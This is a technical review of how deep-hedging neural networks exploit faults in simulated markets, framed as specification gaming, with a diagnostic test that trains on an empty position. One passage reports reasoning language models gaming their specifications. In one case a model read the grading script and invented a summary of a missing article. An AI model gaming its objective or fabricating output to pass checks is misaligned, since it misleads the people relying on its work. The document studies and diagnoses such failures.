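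The method tracks a success probability P, which starts at p and changes with the market. A neural network controls how strongly P reacts to each market move. P has to be a fair game, meaning that its average after each step equals its value before the step, and it has to stay between 0 and 1. In continuous time P can stop when it reaches either boundary, but in a simulation with discrete steps it can jump past the boundary. The program then clips P, moving it back to 0 or 1.

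Clipping P to between 0 and 1 can destroy the fairness. Suppose that P is 0.9 and a strong reaction sends it to 1.9 or −0.1 with equal probability. The average is still 0.9, but clipping changes the two values to 1 and 0, which lowers the average to 0.5. If the cost of the hedge is proportional to the average final P, the reported cost falls by the same proportion, although the hedge is no cheaper.

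The paper's toy problem isolates this effect. The payoff is always 1, so the cost equals the average final P, and every valid strategy costs exactly p. With p = 0.8 and 30 time steps, the trained network reached a cost of 0.6934. This figure comes from about 131,000 new paths, so overfitting does not explain the gap. Limiting the network's reaction near the boundaries kept the standard deviation of each step to at most 60% of the distance to the nearer boundary. With this limit, the cost rose to 0.7998, almost exactly the true value.

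They also derive the error from a single step. If the step has standard deviation s, clipping changes the average of P by

s[H(P/s) − H((1 − P)/s)], with H(x) = φ(x) − xN(−x),

where φ is the normal density. The change is negative when P is above one half, zero at one half and positive below it. With 30 steps, the strongest reaction the network could choose had s = 0.28, which lowers the average from 0.80 to 0.76 in one step. A network that minimises cost should react strongly when P is above one half and weakly when it is below. Bénézet and colleagues say that their numerical results suggest this behaviour. They prove that the error in the toy problem disappears as the number of steps grows, provided that the limit on the reaction does not grow too fast. At 30 steps, however, their bound allows the reported cost to be too low by as much as 0.799.

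The experiment with an actual option is weaker evidence of exploitation. For a one-year put with p = 0.8 in a Black-Scholes market, limiting the reaction reduced the error in the estimated cost from 1.12 to 0.27. But the exact formula gives a cost of about 0.74, and the estimate cannot be negative, so an error of 1.12 means the unrestricted network overestimated the cost. The restriction made the estimate more accurate, but it did not remove a false saving.

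The paper covers only quantile hedging, and extending it to deep hedging is an inference. A plausible case is a simulator with random volatility that replaces negative variances with zero. If a variance of 0.01 moves to 0.03 or −0.01 with equal probability, replacing −0.01 with zero raises the average from 0.01 to 0.015. Buying a variance swap priced using the correct average of 0.01 then gains 0.005 on average, and a network that could trade the swap would learn to buy it.

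### Why training finds these faults

Delta hedging calculates a holding from the share price, the strike, the volatility and the time left, without optimizing for profit. The formula does not use the share's expected return, and the holding is zero when there is no option to hedge. A delta hedger can still profit from a fault by accident, as the seller of the call priced at 20% does, but nothing in the formula would lead her to sell more calls.

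Training, by contrast, adjusts the holdings in whatever direction raises the score. For entropic utility without trading costs, the derivative of the score with respect to the holding δₖ is

E[W(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ)], with W = exp(−λG)/E[exp(−λG)],

where G is the final gain. The weight W is large on paths where the network loses money and small on paths where it gains. If the network has nothing to hedge and holds nothing, W is 1 on every path, and the derivative is simply the expected gain from buying the instrument. Any expected gain or loss therefore moves the network away from zero, whether it comes from a false trend, a mispriced option or clipping.

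For the biased share, the derivative starts at 2, so the network begins to buy. As its holding grows, the paths on which the share falls get more weight. At 0.20 of a share, the weighted probabilities of a rise and a fall are equal, the derivative is zero and training has reached the optimum. With a static arbitrage this balance is impossible, because no positive weights can make the average gain zero. When the network must also hedge an option, G also includes the option's losses, so the same derivative drives both hedging and speculation.

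Simulation also makes weak trends easy to detect. In the market with a 5% trend, a trader would need about 36 years of real data before the average gain was two standard errors from zero. Buehler and colleagues trained on a million simulated paths, where the average gain of 0.60 has a standard error of 0.005 and is therefore more than 100 standard errors from zero.

In *Neural Networks Can Detect Model-Free Static Arbitrage Strategies*, Neufeld and Sester (2024) prove that whenever a market contains a static arbitrage, a neural network can represent it. They look for the cheapest portfolio whose payoff is never negative, which amounts to hedging a payoff of zero. If the portfolio's price is below zero, it is a static arbitrage. The proof does not show that training will find the arbitrage.

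Neufeld and Sester tested training on real option prices. Each case combined five companies from the S&P 500 with ten call options on each, and an existing algorithm determined whether the prices contained an arbitrage. After training on 45,000 cases, the network gave the right answer in 89.2% of 5,000 new ones, but always answering "yes" would have been right in about 76% of them. The network also learned from the algorithm's answers, which deep hedging does not provide. The result depended on the network's design too. They used five hidden layers for their main result, and with ten, the network detected only about 1% of the arbitrages.

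## Whether this is specification gaming

Networks that exploit faults in a simulator resemble many cases that AI researchers call specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for behaviour that meets an objective as literally stated but does not produce the outcome the designer wanted. One of their examples is a robot arm that was meant to learn to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to raise that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

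Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment in the specification, along with the reward, so exploiting a simulator bug also counts as specification gaming. In one case, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to the designer's incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics.

### The argument, premise by premise

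The case for applying the term to exploitative hedging rests on four premises.

1. The trading desk wants to reduce the risk of a position it already has. François and colleagues write that practitioners would not want speculative components that leave this risk unchanged.
2. The objective rewards any gain on a path, whether it comes from a false trend or offsets a loss on the option.
3. The simulator offers a profit that has nothing to do with the option, which means that U*(0) is above zero.
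4. The network collects this profit. In 2021, Buehler and colleagues trained one network with nothing to hedge and another to hedge a digital option, which pays a fixed amount if the share ends beyond the strike. When they subtracted the first network's strategy from the second's, the remaining results closely matched those of a hedge trained without the profit.

If all four premises hold, the network scores highly through behaviour that the desk did not want. The premise about the desk's wishes is the easiest to dispute, because the inventors of deep hedging never ruled out profit. *Deep Bellman Hedging* requires only that trading from an empty portfolio cannot make an infinite amount of money, and the 2018 pricing formula has a term for the finite amount it can make. The inventors clearly foresaw the behaviour, but a desk may still not want it. For a fund that does want hedging and investment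 in a single strategy, the premise is false and the behaviour is not specification gaming.

The extent of the failure also varies. The robot arm stacked nothing, and the strategy Buehler reported from S&P 500 data ignored the derivative altogether, but a network that holds 0.70 of a share when the correct hedge is 0.50 still offsets most of the option's risk.

### A wrong objective, a wrong simulator or too few paths

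In the earlier example, the seller of a call needs half a share to hedge it, and at λ = 0.1 she buys an extra 0.20 if the share has a 60% chance of rising. A network could learn to make the same bet in three situations:

| Real chance of a rise | Chance in the simulator | Rises among the training paths | Bet's effect on the score, new simulated paths | Bet's effect on the score, real market | What is wrong |
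|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | +0.20 | +0.20 | the objective, if the desk only wants a hedge |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | +0.20 | −0.20 | the simulator |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | −0.20 | −0.20 | too few paths |

The last row is a case of overfitting. The network might have trained on only 100 paths, 60 of which happened to rise. Testing it on new paths from the same simulator would expose this, but would not show whether the simulator's own probability is wrong. More training paths reduce overfitting, because the standard error of the proportion of rises falls from 5 percentage points with 100 paths to 0.08 points with 400,000. But if the simulator's 60% is wrong, the network only learns the wrong number more precisely.

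Some researchers use narrower terms. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each test environment a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. They call it a specification problem when the reward differs from this function, and a robustness problem when the two agree but the agent still does badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate faults. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) also separates them, and defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one strategy strictly above another while the true environment reverses the order. The simulator in the second row of the table meets this definition because it ranks a holding of 0.70 above one of 0.50, while the real market does the opposite.

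That paper also proves that exploitation in this sense is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible strategies is large, as it is for a neural network. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a single pair of wrongly ranked strategies makes a model exploitable, even if training would never find them or the mistake would cost almost nothing.

### Four test cases

A strategy that collects a real risk premium is gaming its specification only if the desk did not want that premium. A fund that asks for the highest utility is getting what it wanted. But if a desk's mandate is to hedge, the same trades are gaming even in a perfect simulator, so making the simulator more realistic will not stop them.

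Trading a static arbitrage is the clearest case of gaming, since nobody wants a profit that exists only in the simulation. But if the two contradictory call prices were real quotes, the desk would welcome the same trade. An observer therefore cannot identify gaming from the trades without knowing whether the prices are right.

Memorising the training paths is harder to classify. Suppose a network recognises each path from its first few prices and buys just before the rises. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. Memorising meets this test if the evaluation function is the score on the training paths. But those paths are only a sample, and the network does badly on the actual objective, which is the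 average over all the paths the simulator can produce. Krakovna and colleagues say that gaming comes from a badly specified task and not from a flaw in the learning algorithm. Memorising is a failure of learning, so overfitting is a better name for it.

Departing from delta for a sound reason is not gaming. When trading is expensive, a network may leave a small mismatch between its holding and delta because correcting it would cost more than the risk is worth. The 2018 network trained at the 99% level accepted a worse average result in exchange for smaller extreme losses, which is also sound because its objective is meant to produce that trade-off. Krakovna and colleagues compare such welcome surprises to Move 37, an unexpected and pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol. They place welcome and unwelcome surprises on one spectrum and acknowledge having no objective way to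 tell them apart.

### The objection that the network did what it was told

The definition of gaming already assumes that the network maximised the score it was given, so a sceptic who points this out has not shown that the label is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues point out that gaming is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because it shows that the algorithm can find unexpected ways to reach a goal. Neufeld and Sester deliberately trained their network to find static arbitrage. For someone who needs a hedge, the same ability is a problem. Neither view requires the network to have motives, and the responsibility lies with whoever wrote the objective and the simulator.

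The term seems worth keeping despite a better objection, that it adds nothing to "model error", which banks have dealt with for decades. An ordinary model error affects a hedge only where the hedge happens to depend on it, whereas training searches for the errors that raise the score. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. Better training can therefore make the hedge worse, which people don't usually expect of model error.

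### Similar behaviour in other systems

The sliding robot exploited a hand-written physics engine. Learned world models, which are neural networks trained to predict how an environment responds to actions, are closer to the generative simulators used in deep hedging. *RENEW* (2026) traces the exploitation of these models to papers from 2018 and 2019. An agent finds situations that the model predicts wrongly and earns returns there that it cannot earn in the true environment.

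*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example from a text-based game. The agent tried dancing in a closet, and the world model generated a reward of ten points along with a message that dancing was impossible there. The agent took the points as evidence that silly actions earn rewards and tried singing next. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes the same danger for robots trained on predicted video, and reduces the influence that badly hallucinated segments have on training.

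Exploitation does not always happen. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which an agent swings up a two-link pendulum, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. According to the paper, this is likely because the agent predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Deep hedging has neither protection, since it optimises over whole paths of 30 or 63 days and the trading rule stays fixed after training.

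The most recent evidence on language models concerns reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty and the grading script checked only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and invented a summary of the missing article. Every frontier model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning did so between 32% and 170% more often than its predecessor.

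Explicit instructions not to use a particular exploit lowered the rate of gaming for all but one model, but some gaming remained. A hedging network cannot receive such instructions because its inputs are prices and holdings, so the desk can specify what it wants only through the objective, the trading limits and the training market. However, the cause of gaming is easier to identify in hedging. The derivative of a hedging objective shows directly how a false profit changes the network's holdings, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

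### A theory of "ghost arbitrage"

In *Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2025) applies the idea of gaming to option prices. A program generates volatility surfaces without static arbitrage, and a neural world model learns to predict each surface from earlier ones. The model's training does not penalise arbitrage, so the predicted surfaces sometimes violate the butterfly and calendar conditions. Trading agents then train only in the world model.

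Zhang splits an agent's gain at each step into two parts. The lawful part is what the agent would have gained if the predicted surface were replaced by the nearest one that satisfies the conditions. The rest is "ghost arbitrage". The same split can be applied to prices. In the earlier example, the calls with strikes 100 and 105 cost 5.0 and 5.5. The nearest prices that do not rise with the strike are 5.25 for both. A trader who buys the 100 call and sells the 105 call collects 0.5 at the original prices and nothing at the corrected ones, so the 0.5 is ghost arbitrage. At the corrected prices, the pair costs nothing but can still pay up to 5, and the split counts that payoff as lawful.

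The split also classes most of the false profits described so far as lawful, because neither a false trend in the share nor options priced at 20% volatility on a share that moves at 15% violates either condition. It can also class valid prices as unlawful. Zhang's proof treats the butterfly condition as a requirement that total variance w be convex in the log-strike k, but the exact condition given earlier is looser in places. Where k and w′ are both zero, for instance, it requires only that w″ be at least −2.

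The incentive theorem assumes that some simple strategy earns a lawful gain within ε of the best possible. Let L be that strategy's lawful gain and J* the highest total gain that any strategy can earn in the world model. If J* is greater than L + ε, the strategy that earns J* must have a ghost gain of at least

J* − L − ε.

With L = 0.019, ε = 0.001 and J* = 0.030, at least 0.010 of the gain is ghost arbitrage. The proof correctly subtracts L and ε from J*, but the result depends mainly on the assumption, which Zhang calls a design choice. If the world model contained a complicated false trend, an elaborate strategy could earn far more lawful gain than any simple one, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also describes the best possible strategy, which training may not find.

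A second part of the theorem is about training. Once an agent's lawful gain reaches a local maximum, the gradient of its total gain equals the gradient of its ghost gain, so any further improvement starts with ghost arbitrage. This is also correct, and training exploits other false profits in the same way.

Zhang next considers a soft penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the surface's violations from the agent's reward. A "no-free-lunch" theorem states that an agent cannot earn clearly more than the simple strategies without having worse violations or violations that grow more under stress. The main proof contains an error. It assumes that the average ghost gain is at least α times the average penalty, minus β, which makes the penalty at most (ghost gain + β)/α, but it then uses that figure as a minimum. The appendix proves the theorem from a different assumption that already contains most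 of the conclusion, namely that an agent can earn more ghost arbitrage than a reference strategy only if at least one of its violation measures is worse.

The appendix's assumption fails in an ordinary hedging simulator, where prices do not react to trades. The penalty depends on the surface and not on the agent's trades, so it is the same for every strategy. An agent that buys the 100 call and sells the 105 call gets the same penalty as one that never trades, so subtracting the penalty does not change what the agent learns. Zhang suggests, for future work, penalizing the ghost gain itself, which would avoid this problem.

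### The volatility experiment

Zhang trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on episodes of about 64 steps, with one run for each setting. Zhang compared the agents with three strategies that involve no training.

| Strategy | Average gain per step | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Never trading | 0.0191 | 0.0055 |
| Following the trend in volatility | 0.0146 | 0.0053 |
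| Random trades | 0.0099 | 0.0055 |
| PPO without a penalty | −0.0022 | 0.0070 |
| PPO, penalty weight 5 | −0.0202 | 0.0065 |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | −0.0175 | 0.0037 |
| PPO, penalty weight 20 | −0.0204 | 0.0040 |
| PPO, penalty weight 40 | −0.0092 | 0.0047 |
| PPO without a penalty, version chosen for few violations | −0.0223 | 0.0079 |

Every trained agent lost money on average and did worse than random trading. The incentive theorem is about an agent that beats the simple strategies by collecting ghost arbitrage, and no agent in the experiment beat them. Zhang writes that the agent without a penalty earns high profits in the world model, but its reported average is a loss.

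Every penalty in the table is positive, and the original, arbitrage-free surfaces have a penalty of zero, so the results must come from the world model's own predictions. Losses could have been a sign of exploitation if the agents had trained in the world model and then traded on the original surfaces.

The positive gain from never trading depends on the definition of gain, for which the paper gives no formula. The paper says only that this gain comes from the cash flows of the position the agent is supposed to hedge, such as a short option. An option seller can earn money on average but should sometimes lose a lot. Here, never trading gains 0.0139 on average even in the worst 5% of steps. (The paper defines this figure as a loss, but its comparisons make sense only if it is a gain.) A stress test that quadruples long-term variance and doubles short-term volatility barely changes the average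 gain, from 0.0191 to 0.0193. The position seems to provide a steady income with almost no risk. If so, not trading is probably close to the best strategy, and PPO failed to find it.

The penalised agents did not reach their optimum either. When strategies are optimal for their penalty weights, a higher weight cannot produce a higher average penalty, because if it did, swapping the two strategies would improve at least one of the scores. In the experiment, the average penalty rose from 0.0037 at a weight of 10 to 0.0047 at a weight of 40. Never trading also beats the agent trained at a weight of 10 on that agent's own objective, scoring −0.036 against −0.055.

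The experiment therefore does not show exploitation, and it provides little evidence about whether soft penalties prevent it. The only hint comes from a single run, in which the agent trained without a penalty had a higher average penalty than the agent that never traded (0.0070 against 0.0055). Zhang does not report the ghost gain of any agent, although the method can calculate it at every step. An agent would show evidence of exploitation if it earned more than the agent that never traded in the world model but lost that advantage on the original surfaces.

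## Testing with an empty position

A researcher can test whether a simulator rewards speculation by training the network with nothing to hedge. The researcher sets the payoff Z to zero, trains the same network with the same objective, costs and limits, and scores it on fresh paths. Never trading scores zero, so a score clearly above zero means that U*(0) is above zero and the simulated market rewards trades that hedge nothing.

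The network needs the same inputs as before, because some profits depend on them. Suppose a share moves by 10 every day, starts up or down with equal probability, and then has a 60% chance of repeating the previous day's direction. Its average gain is zero on every day of the simulation. But a network given the previous move as an input can make money on average by buying after a rise and selling short after a fall. Buehler and colleagues plotted the average gain on each call and put in their formula-based simulator against the cost of trading it. Such a plot is quick to make, but it would not show that this share can be traded at a profit.

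### Why the result carries over to a real hedge

A desk never runs its network with an empty position, so the test is useful only if the same speculation appears in real hedges. It does under entropic utility without trading costs, because the learned hedge is then, according to Buehler and colleagues, the sum of a pure hedge and the best strategy for an empty position.

The proof takes a few lines. Write g(δ) for the trading gain of a strategy δ, and δ⁰ for the best strategy with an empty position. Any strategy can be written as δ⁰ + η. Without costs, gains add up, so g(δ⁰ + η) = g(δ⁰) + g(η). Now give each path the weight W = exp(−λg(δ⁰))/E[exp(−λg(δ⁰))], and write E_W for averages under these weights. Then

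E[exp(−λ(Z + g(δ⁰ + η)))] = E[exp(−λg(δ⁰))] · E_W[exp(−λ(Z + g(η)))].

Taking logarithms and dividing by −λ gives

U(Z + g(δ⁰ + η)) = U*(0) + U_W(Z + g(η)),

where U_W is entropic utility under the new weights. The first term on the right does not depend on η. The network therefore does best by choosing the η that hedges Z under the new weights and adding δ⁰ to it. Under these weights no instrument has an expected gain, because δ⁰ is optimal and any remaining expected gain would allow a better strategy. So η is a pure hedge, and δ⁰ is the same whatever the desk is hedging.

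The share that goes from 100 to 110 with a probability of 60%, and otherwise to 90, shows the split in numbers. With λ = 0.1 and nothing to hedge, a holding of h shares gains or loses 10h, so training minimises

0.6e⁻ʰ + 0.4eʰ.

The minimum is where the two terms are equal, at h = ½ log 1.5 = 0.203. Each term is then 0.4899, and U*(0) = −10 log 0.9798 = 0.204.

Suppose the network must hedge a short call with strike 100. If it holds 0.5 + h shares, it ends with −5 + 10h after a rise and −5 − 10h after a fall. This is the same problem as before with 5 subtracted from both outcomes, so the best h is again 0.203. The network therefore holds 0.703 shares, while the pure hedge is 0.5.

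A desk that checked only the network's prices would miss the extra 0.203. The best score with the call is −5 + 0.204 = −4.796, so the pricing formula p = U*(0) − U*(Z) gives exactly 5, the correct price. The value of the speculation appears in both terms and cancels.

With trading costs, the split is no longer exact, because the gain from the combined strategy no longer equals the sum of the separate gains. If the hedge requires selling a fifth of a share and the speculation requires buying a fifth, the network makes no trade and pays no costs, whereas two separate strategies would each pay. Buehler and colleagues prove that, with such costs, hedging Z under the new weights is worth at most U*(Z) − U*(0). Subtracting the empty-position strategy from a learned hedge then gives only an approximation of the hedging part.

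The subtraction worked well in the digital-option experiment described earlier, in which Buehler and colleagues hedged with the share and two at-the-money calls maturing in 20 and 40 days. The comparison covers only the final gains on one position, so the daily holdings may still have differed.

### Running the test

A single training run can give a misleading answer in either direction. The following procedure guards against the most likely errors.

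1. **Train with an empty position.** Change only Z. A network that also sees other market data provides a stricter test of the simulator, but may find profits that the hedging network cannot exploit.
2. **Score the network on fresh paths.** Report the standard error as well as the score. With 100,000 fresh paths, the score of 0.204 in the example has a standard error of about 0.006.
3. **Repeat the training from several random starting points.** *Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* provides a precedent, with 20 trainings at each level of risk aversion.
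4. **Train with the real trading costs and again with none.** The run with costs shows whether speculation pays for itself. The run without costs also finds trends that are too small to trade on alone.
5. **Loosen the position limits and train again.** This shows whether the network had chosen the size of its position or the limit had.
6. **Inspect the trades.** The instruments that the network buys and sells usually point to the fault.

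U*(0) is the best score that any strategy can reach, so one network with a clearly positive score on fresh paths proves that the profit exists, even if the other runs found nothing. Twenty runs without a profit are much weaker evidence that there is none, because all of them may have missed it. *Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used its 20 trainings for a different purpose, to measure how much the learned hedges varied.

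Under entropic utility, with no position limits and with costs that are zero or proportional to the trade, halving λ doubles both the best holding and U*(0), to 0.405 shares and 0.408 in the example. If a network's position does not double, either a limit is restricting it or training has not reached the optimum. Buehler and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, a profit at one value of the risk aversion λ implies a profit at every value.

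### False alarms

A network can trade with an empty position even if the simulator is fair. Suppose the share is equally likely to rise or fall, but 520 of the 1,000 training paths happen to rise. The best holding on those paths is ½ log(520/480), or 0.04 shares, which scores +0.008 on them and −0.008 on fresh paths. An imbalance at least this large occurs in about 22% of samples of 1,000 paths, so some trading is weak evidence of a fault.

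The problem shrinks with more training paths and grows with more flexible networks. On N fair paths, each free parameter in a strategy raises the training score by about 1/(2λN) on average and lowers the score on fresh paths by about the same amount. With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 paths, that is about 0.005 per parameter. A strategy with 1,000 free parameters would need about a million paths to bring the total down to 0.005.

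Choosing the best of several runs can cause a false alarm even on fresh paths. If 20 worthless strategies each have a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above zero, and their errors are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one will. Picking the best run on one set of fresh paths and scoring it on another avoids this problem.

### Reading a positive result

A profit in this test can come from a fault in the simulator or from a real risk premium. To find out which, the desk has to identify the trade and compare it with market data.

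The faults described earlier lead to different trades:

| Fault in the simulator | Likely trades with an empty position | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| False upward trend in the share | buy at the start and hold | gains follow the share price |
| Returns that past prices predict only by chance | switch between long and short | costs remove much of the profit |
| Options priced above the share's actual volatility | sell calls and puts, hedge them with the share | losses come from unusually large moves |
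| Option prices that contradict each other | buy some options and sell others in fixed proportions | no path loses money |
| Negative variances replaced with zero | buy variance swaps when variance is low | profit shrinks with shorter time steps |

Real simulators may contain several faults at once, and the network will combine the trades that exploit them. Removing one instrument at a time and retraining helps to separate the faults. If the profit disappears when the network can trade only the share, the fault involves the option prices. The most convincing confirmation is to correct the suspected fault and find that U*(0) falls to zero.

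The size of U*(0) also carries information. Buehler and colleagues show that finding the best empty-position strategy is equivalent to finding the martingale measure closest to the simulator's own probabilities. For entropic utility without costs, the distance is the relative entropy

D = E_Q[log(dQ/dP)],

and U*(0) = D/λ. In the example, D is 0.0204. If the real share is as likely to fall as to rise, each day of real data adds 0.0204 on average to the logarithm of the odds against the simulator. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 147 days.

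For the share with a 5% trend and 15% volatility, D is only 0.0066 per 30-day path, so reaching the same odds would take about 54 years. A desk can therefore check the profit against its records when D is large, but not when D is small. At low risk aversion, the network may still bet heavily on a profit that the desk can neither confirm nor refute.

### Positions at their limits

A network that trades as much as its limits allow may have found a static arbitrage. In the earlier example of the contradictory calls, doubling the limit would double the network's position.

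Under CVaR, however, the network also expands any statistical arbitrage to the limit, because the score grows in proportion to the position's size. In the same simulator, the network buys as much of the biased share as it can at CVaR levels below 20% and none at higher levels. In *Deep Bellman Hedging*, Buehler and colleagues call this linear growth unnatural, since they would usually expect risk to grow faster than the position.

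Training again with entropic utility is more informative, because the network then settles at 0.203 of the biased share but still takes the contradictory calls to any limit. A trade with little risk can also reach the limit unless the limit is loose enough. For the one-year calls priced at 20% volatility and hedged daily with a share whose volatility is 15%, the best position at λ = 0.1 is to sell about 180 calls if the hedging errors are normal. Under a limit of 100 the network would sell 100, and only a limit above 180 or so would show that the position stops growing.

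Finding no losses on the fresh paths does not prove that a trade is riskless either. A loss that occurs on average once in a million paths is missing from about 90% of test sets with 100,000 paths. For a fixed combination of options with the same maturity, the researcher can instead calculate the payoff at every possible final share price, as in the earlier table for the two calls.

### Published uses

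Few published studies use the test. Buehler and colleagues train a network on an empty position mainly to construct new path weights, then train another after reweighting to confirm that the profit is gone. No other group appears to have published the test as a check on a simulator.

The closest experiment is in *Efficient Learning of Nested Deep Hedging using Multiple Options* (Hirano, Imajo and colleagues, 2023). Its hedging network hedges an option by trading the share and other options, whose prices come either from the Black-Scholes formula or from additional neural networks. The paper reports significant arbitrage opportunities with the Black-Scholes prices and none with the network prices. But the hedging network always starts by selling an option, so a better result may come from better hedging as well as from false profit. Starting it with an empty position would separate these two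 effects.

Their equations also suggest a simpler explanation than their own, which is based on the Black-Scholes formula ignoring trading costs. The simulated share follows a Heston model without a trend, so trading it earns nothing on average and costs money. The pricing networks maximise average cash flow, so their best strategy is not to trade. The price they should learn is then the option's average payoff, at which no option has an expected gain. The Black-Scholes prices use the current volatility, whereas volatility in the Heston model tends to return to a long-run level. The formula therefore tends to overprice options when volatility is high and underprice them when it is low, even if trading is free.

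Other researchers look for speculation without emptying the position. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) examines whether a network's option holdings rise and fall with the risk premium on those options. Neufeld and Sester train networks with nothing to hedge, but they do so to find static arbitrage in quoted prices.

### Faults that the test misses

Setting Z to zero hides errors that affect only the hedged payoff. Suppose the network can trade only the share, which has no trend and a volatility of 15% in the simulator. No strategy has an expected gain, so the simulator passes the test. If the real volatility is 30%, a one-year at-the-money call costs about twice as much to replicate as in the simulator, and the desk will sell it far too cheaply. The test also misses the clipping error in quantile hedging, which lowers the reported cost of covering a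 payoff, because a payoff of zero costs nothing with or without clipping.

Trends smaller than the trading costs can also escape the test and still distort a hedge. A cost of 2 per share is enough to stop the network from buying the biased share with an empty position. The seller of the call has to buy shares anyway, and at a cost of c per share her best holding is

½[1 + log((10 − c)/(10 + c)) + log(p/(1 − p))],

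where p is the probability of a rise, provided that the result is positive. With c = 2 and a fair coin, she should hold 0.297 shares, because full protection is too expensive. With p = 60%, the network holds 0.500. The difference is again 0.203, and if the real coin is fair it lowers her score by 0.20. The learned holding also happens to equal the textbook delta, so it would look sound. Running the test without costs reveals the problem, since the network then buys 0.203 shares with nothing to hedge.

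A weak optimiser may fail to find the profit. Training minimises the average of exp(−λG), where G is the final gain. If a network ends 1% above the lowest possible average, its score is log(1.01)/λ below the maximum. At λ = 0.1 this shortfall is 0.10, nearly half of the 0.204 available in the example. Buehler and colleagues use the same expression to bound the profit that can remain after an imperfect reweighting, but they treat the size of the error as unknown.

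A researcher can estimate how much an optimiser misses by adding a known profit to the simulator. If the network misses an added trend, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. Buehler and colleagues did something similar with the 5% trend, for which the exact value of D is known. They measured the network's estimate every 100 training steps on a separate set of a million paths, and it converged to the correct value. That market had only one share, so the result does not guarantee success with dozens of options. More data may not help if the network's design is the problem. Neufeld and Sester obtained similar profits with training sets of 5,000 to 45,000 cases, whereas changing the number of layers had a large effect.

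The objective itself can hide speculation. At the 50% level, for example, François and colleagues found a difference strategy that was profitable but not formally a statistical arbitrage. They warn that removing statistical arbitrage may therefore not stop a network from speculating.

A network can pass the test and still speculate because of the position it hedges. Suppose a desk has a 50% chance of owing 100, for reasons unrelated to the biased share, and trains its network on CVaR at the 50% level. With an empty position, buying any number of shares gives a positive CVaR, so the network does not trade. With the debt, the worst half of the outcomes are those in which the desk must pay. The share still rises in 60% of them, so each share bought improves their average by 2. The network buys five shares, because with more than five, outcomes in which the desk owes nothing but the share falls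 would enter the worst half. CVaR falls from 100 to 90, although the shares do nothing to offset the debt. Under entropic utility, the network would hold 0.203 shares with or without the debt, so the test would detect the speculation.

Entropic utility also misses a profitable trade, the short sale of a falling Black-Scholes share, because it rates the trade at minus infinity. *Deep Bellman Hedging* lists a milder objective, truncated entropy, which penalises losses quadratically instead of exponentially. Under that objective, a small short position in the falling share scores above zero, so training a network with nothing to hedge rewards it for taking the position.

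## Comparing the learned hedge with a standard hedge

A researcher can check a trained network for speculation without training another one. She subtracts the holding of a standard hedge, such as delta, from the network's holding on each day and examines the remainder as a separate trade, called the difference strategy. In the market with the biased share, the network holds 0.703 of a share against a call whose delta is 0.5, so the difference strategy holds 0.203 of a share.

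The option drops out of this comparison. As before, Z is the position's payoff and g(δ) the trading gain of a strategy δ. A desk that follows the network ends with Z + g(δ), and a desk that follows delta ends with Z + g(Δ). Without trading costs, the gap between them is

g(δ) − g(Δ) = g(δ − Δ).

The option's payoff is the same under both hedges, so the difference in their profit and loss depends only on the learned hedge's extra trades. The researcher can check whether these trades are a statistical arbitrage.

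The equality fails when there are trading costs. If the network buys 0.5 of a share and the reference hedge buys 0.7, the network saves the cost of trading 0.2, but the difference strategy pays to sell 0.2. The difference strategy's costs are never lower than the network's costs minus the reference hedge's, so it looks less profitable than it should, and a small speculative profit can go undetected.

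### When delta hedging is perfect

Horikawa and Nakagawa (2024) state a theorem that the difference strategy, the learned hedge minus delta, is the trading strategy that would be best with nothing to hedge. They assume zero interest, no trading costs, an option that delta hedging reproduces exactly, and the existence of a unique best trading strategy. The theorem appears in *ディープヘッジとデルタヘッジの関連性と統計的裁定戦略の活用*, Japanese slides on their paper *Relationship between deep hedging and delta hedging*.

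If delta hedging reproduces the payoff from a premium p, then the short option and its delta hedge are together worth −p on every path, so Z + g(δ) = −p + g(δ − Δ). Since p is fixed and doesn't affect which strategy is best, choosing the best δ is the same as choosing the best δ − Δ for an empty position. The similar split under entropic utility doesn't need a perfectly hedgeable option, but this argument also covers other risk measures.

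Under the theorem, a learned hedge can involve no speculation, because Horikawa and Nakagawa count any strategy that is no riskier than doing nothing as statistical arbitrage, including never trading. In a market without a trend, the extra strategy is zero and the network should learn the delta hedge.

The test of the theorem used an at-the-money call, with a share priced at 1, a volatility of 20%, 20 trades and entropic utility at λ = 1. As the trend rose from zero to 20% a year, the gap between the learned hedge and delta grew. Subtracting both delta and the best trading strategy, calculated separately, from the learned hedge left almost nothing. The speculative part is large at this level of risk aversion. By the formula μ/(λσ²), a 5% trend justifies 1.25 extra shares, while the hedge itself needs only about half a share. Raising λ to 10 would cut the extra holding to 0.125 and leave the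 delta part unchanged.

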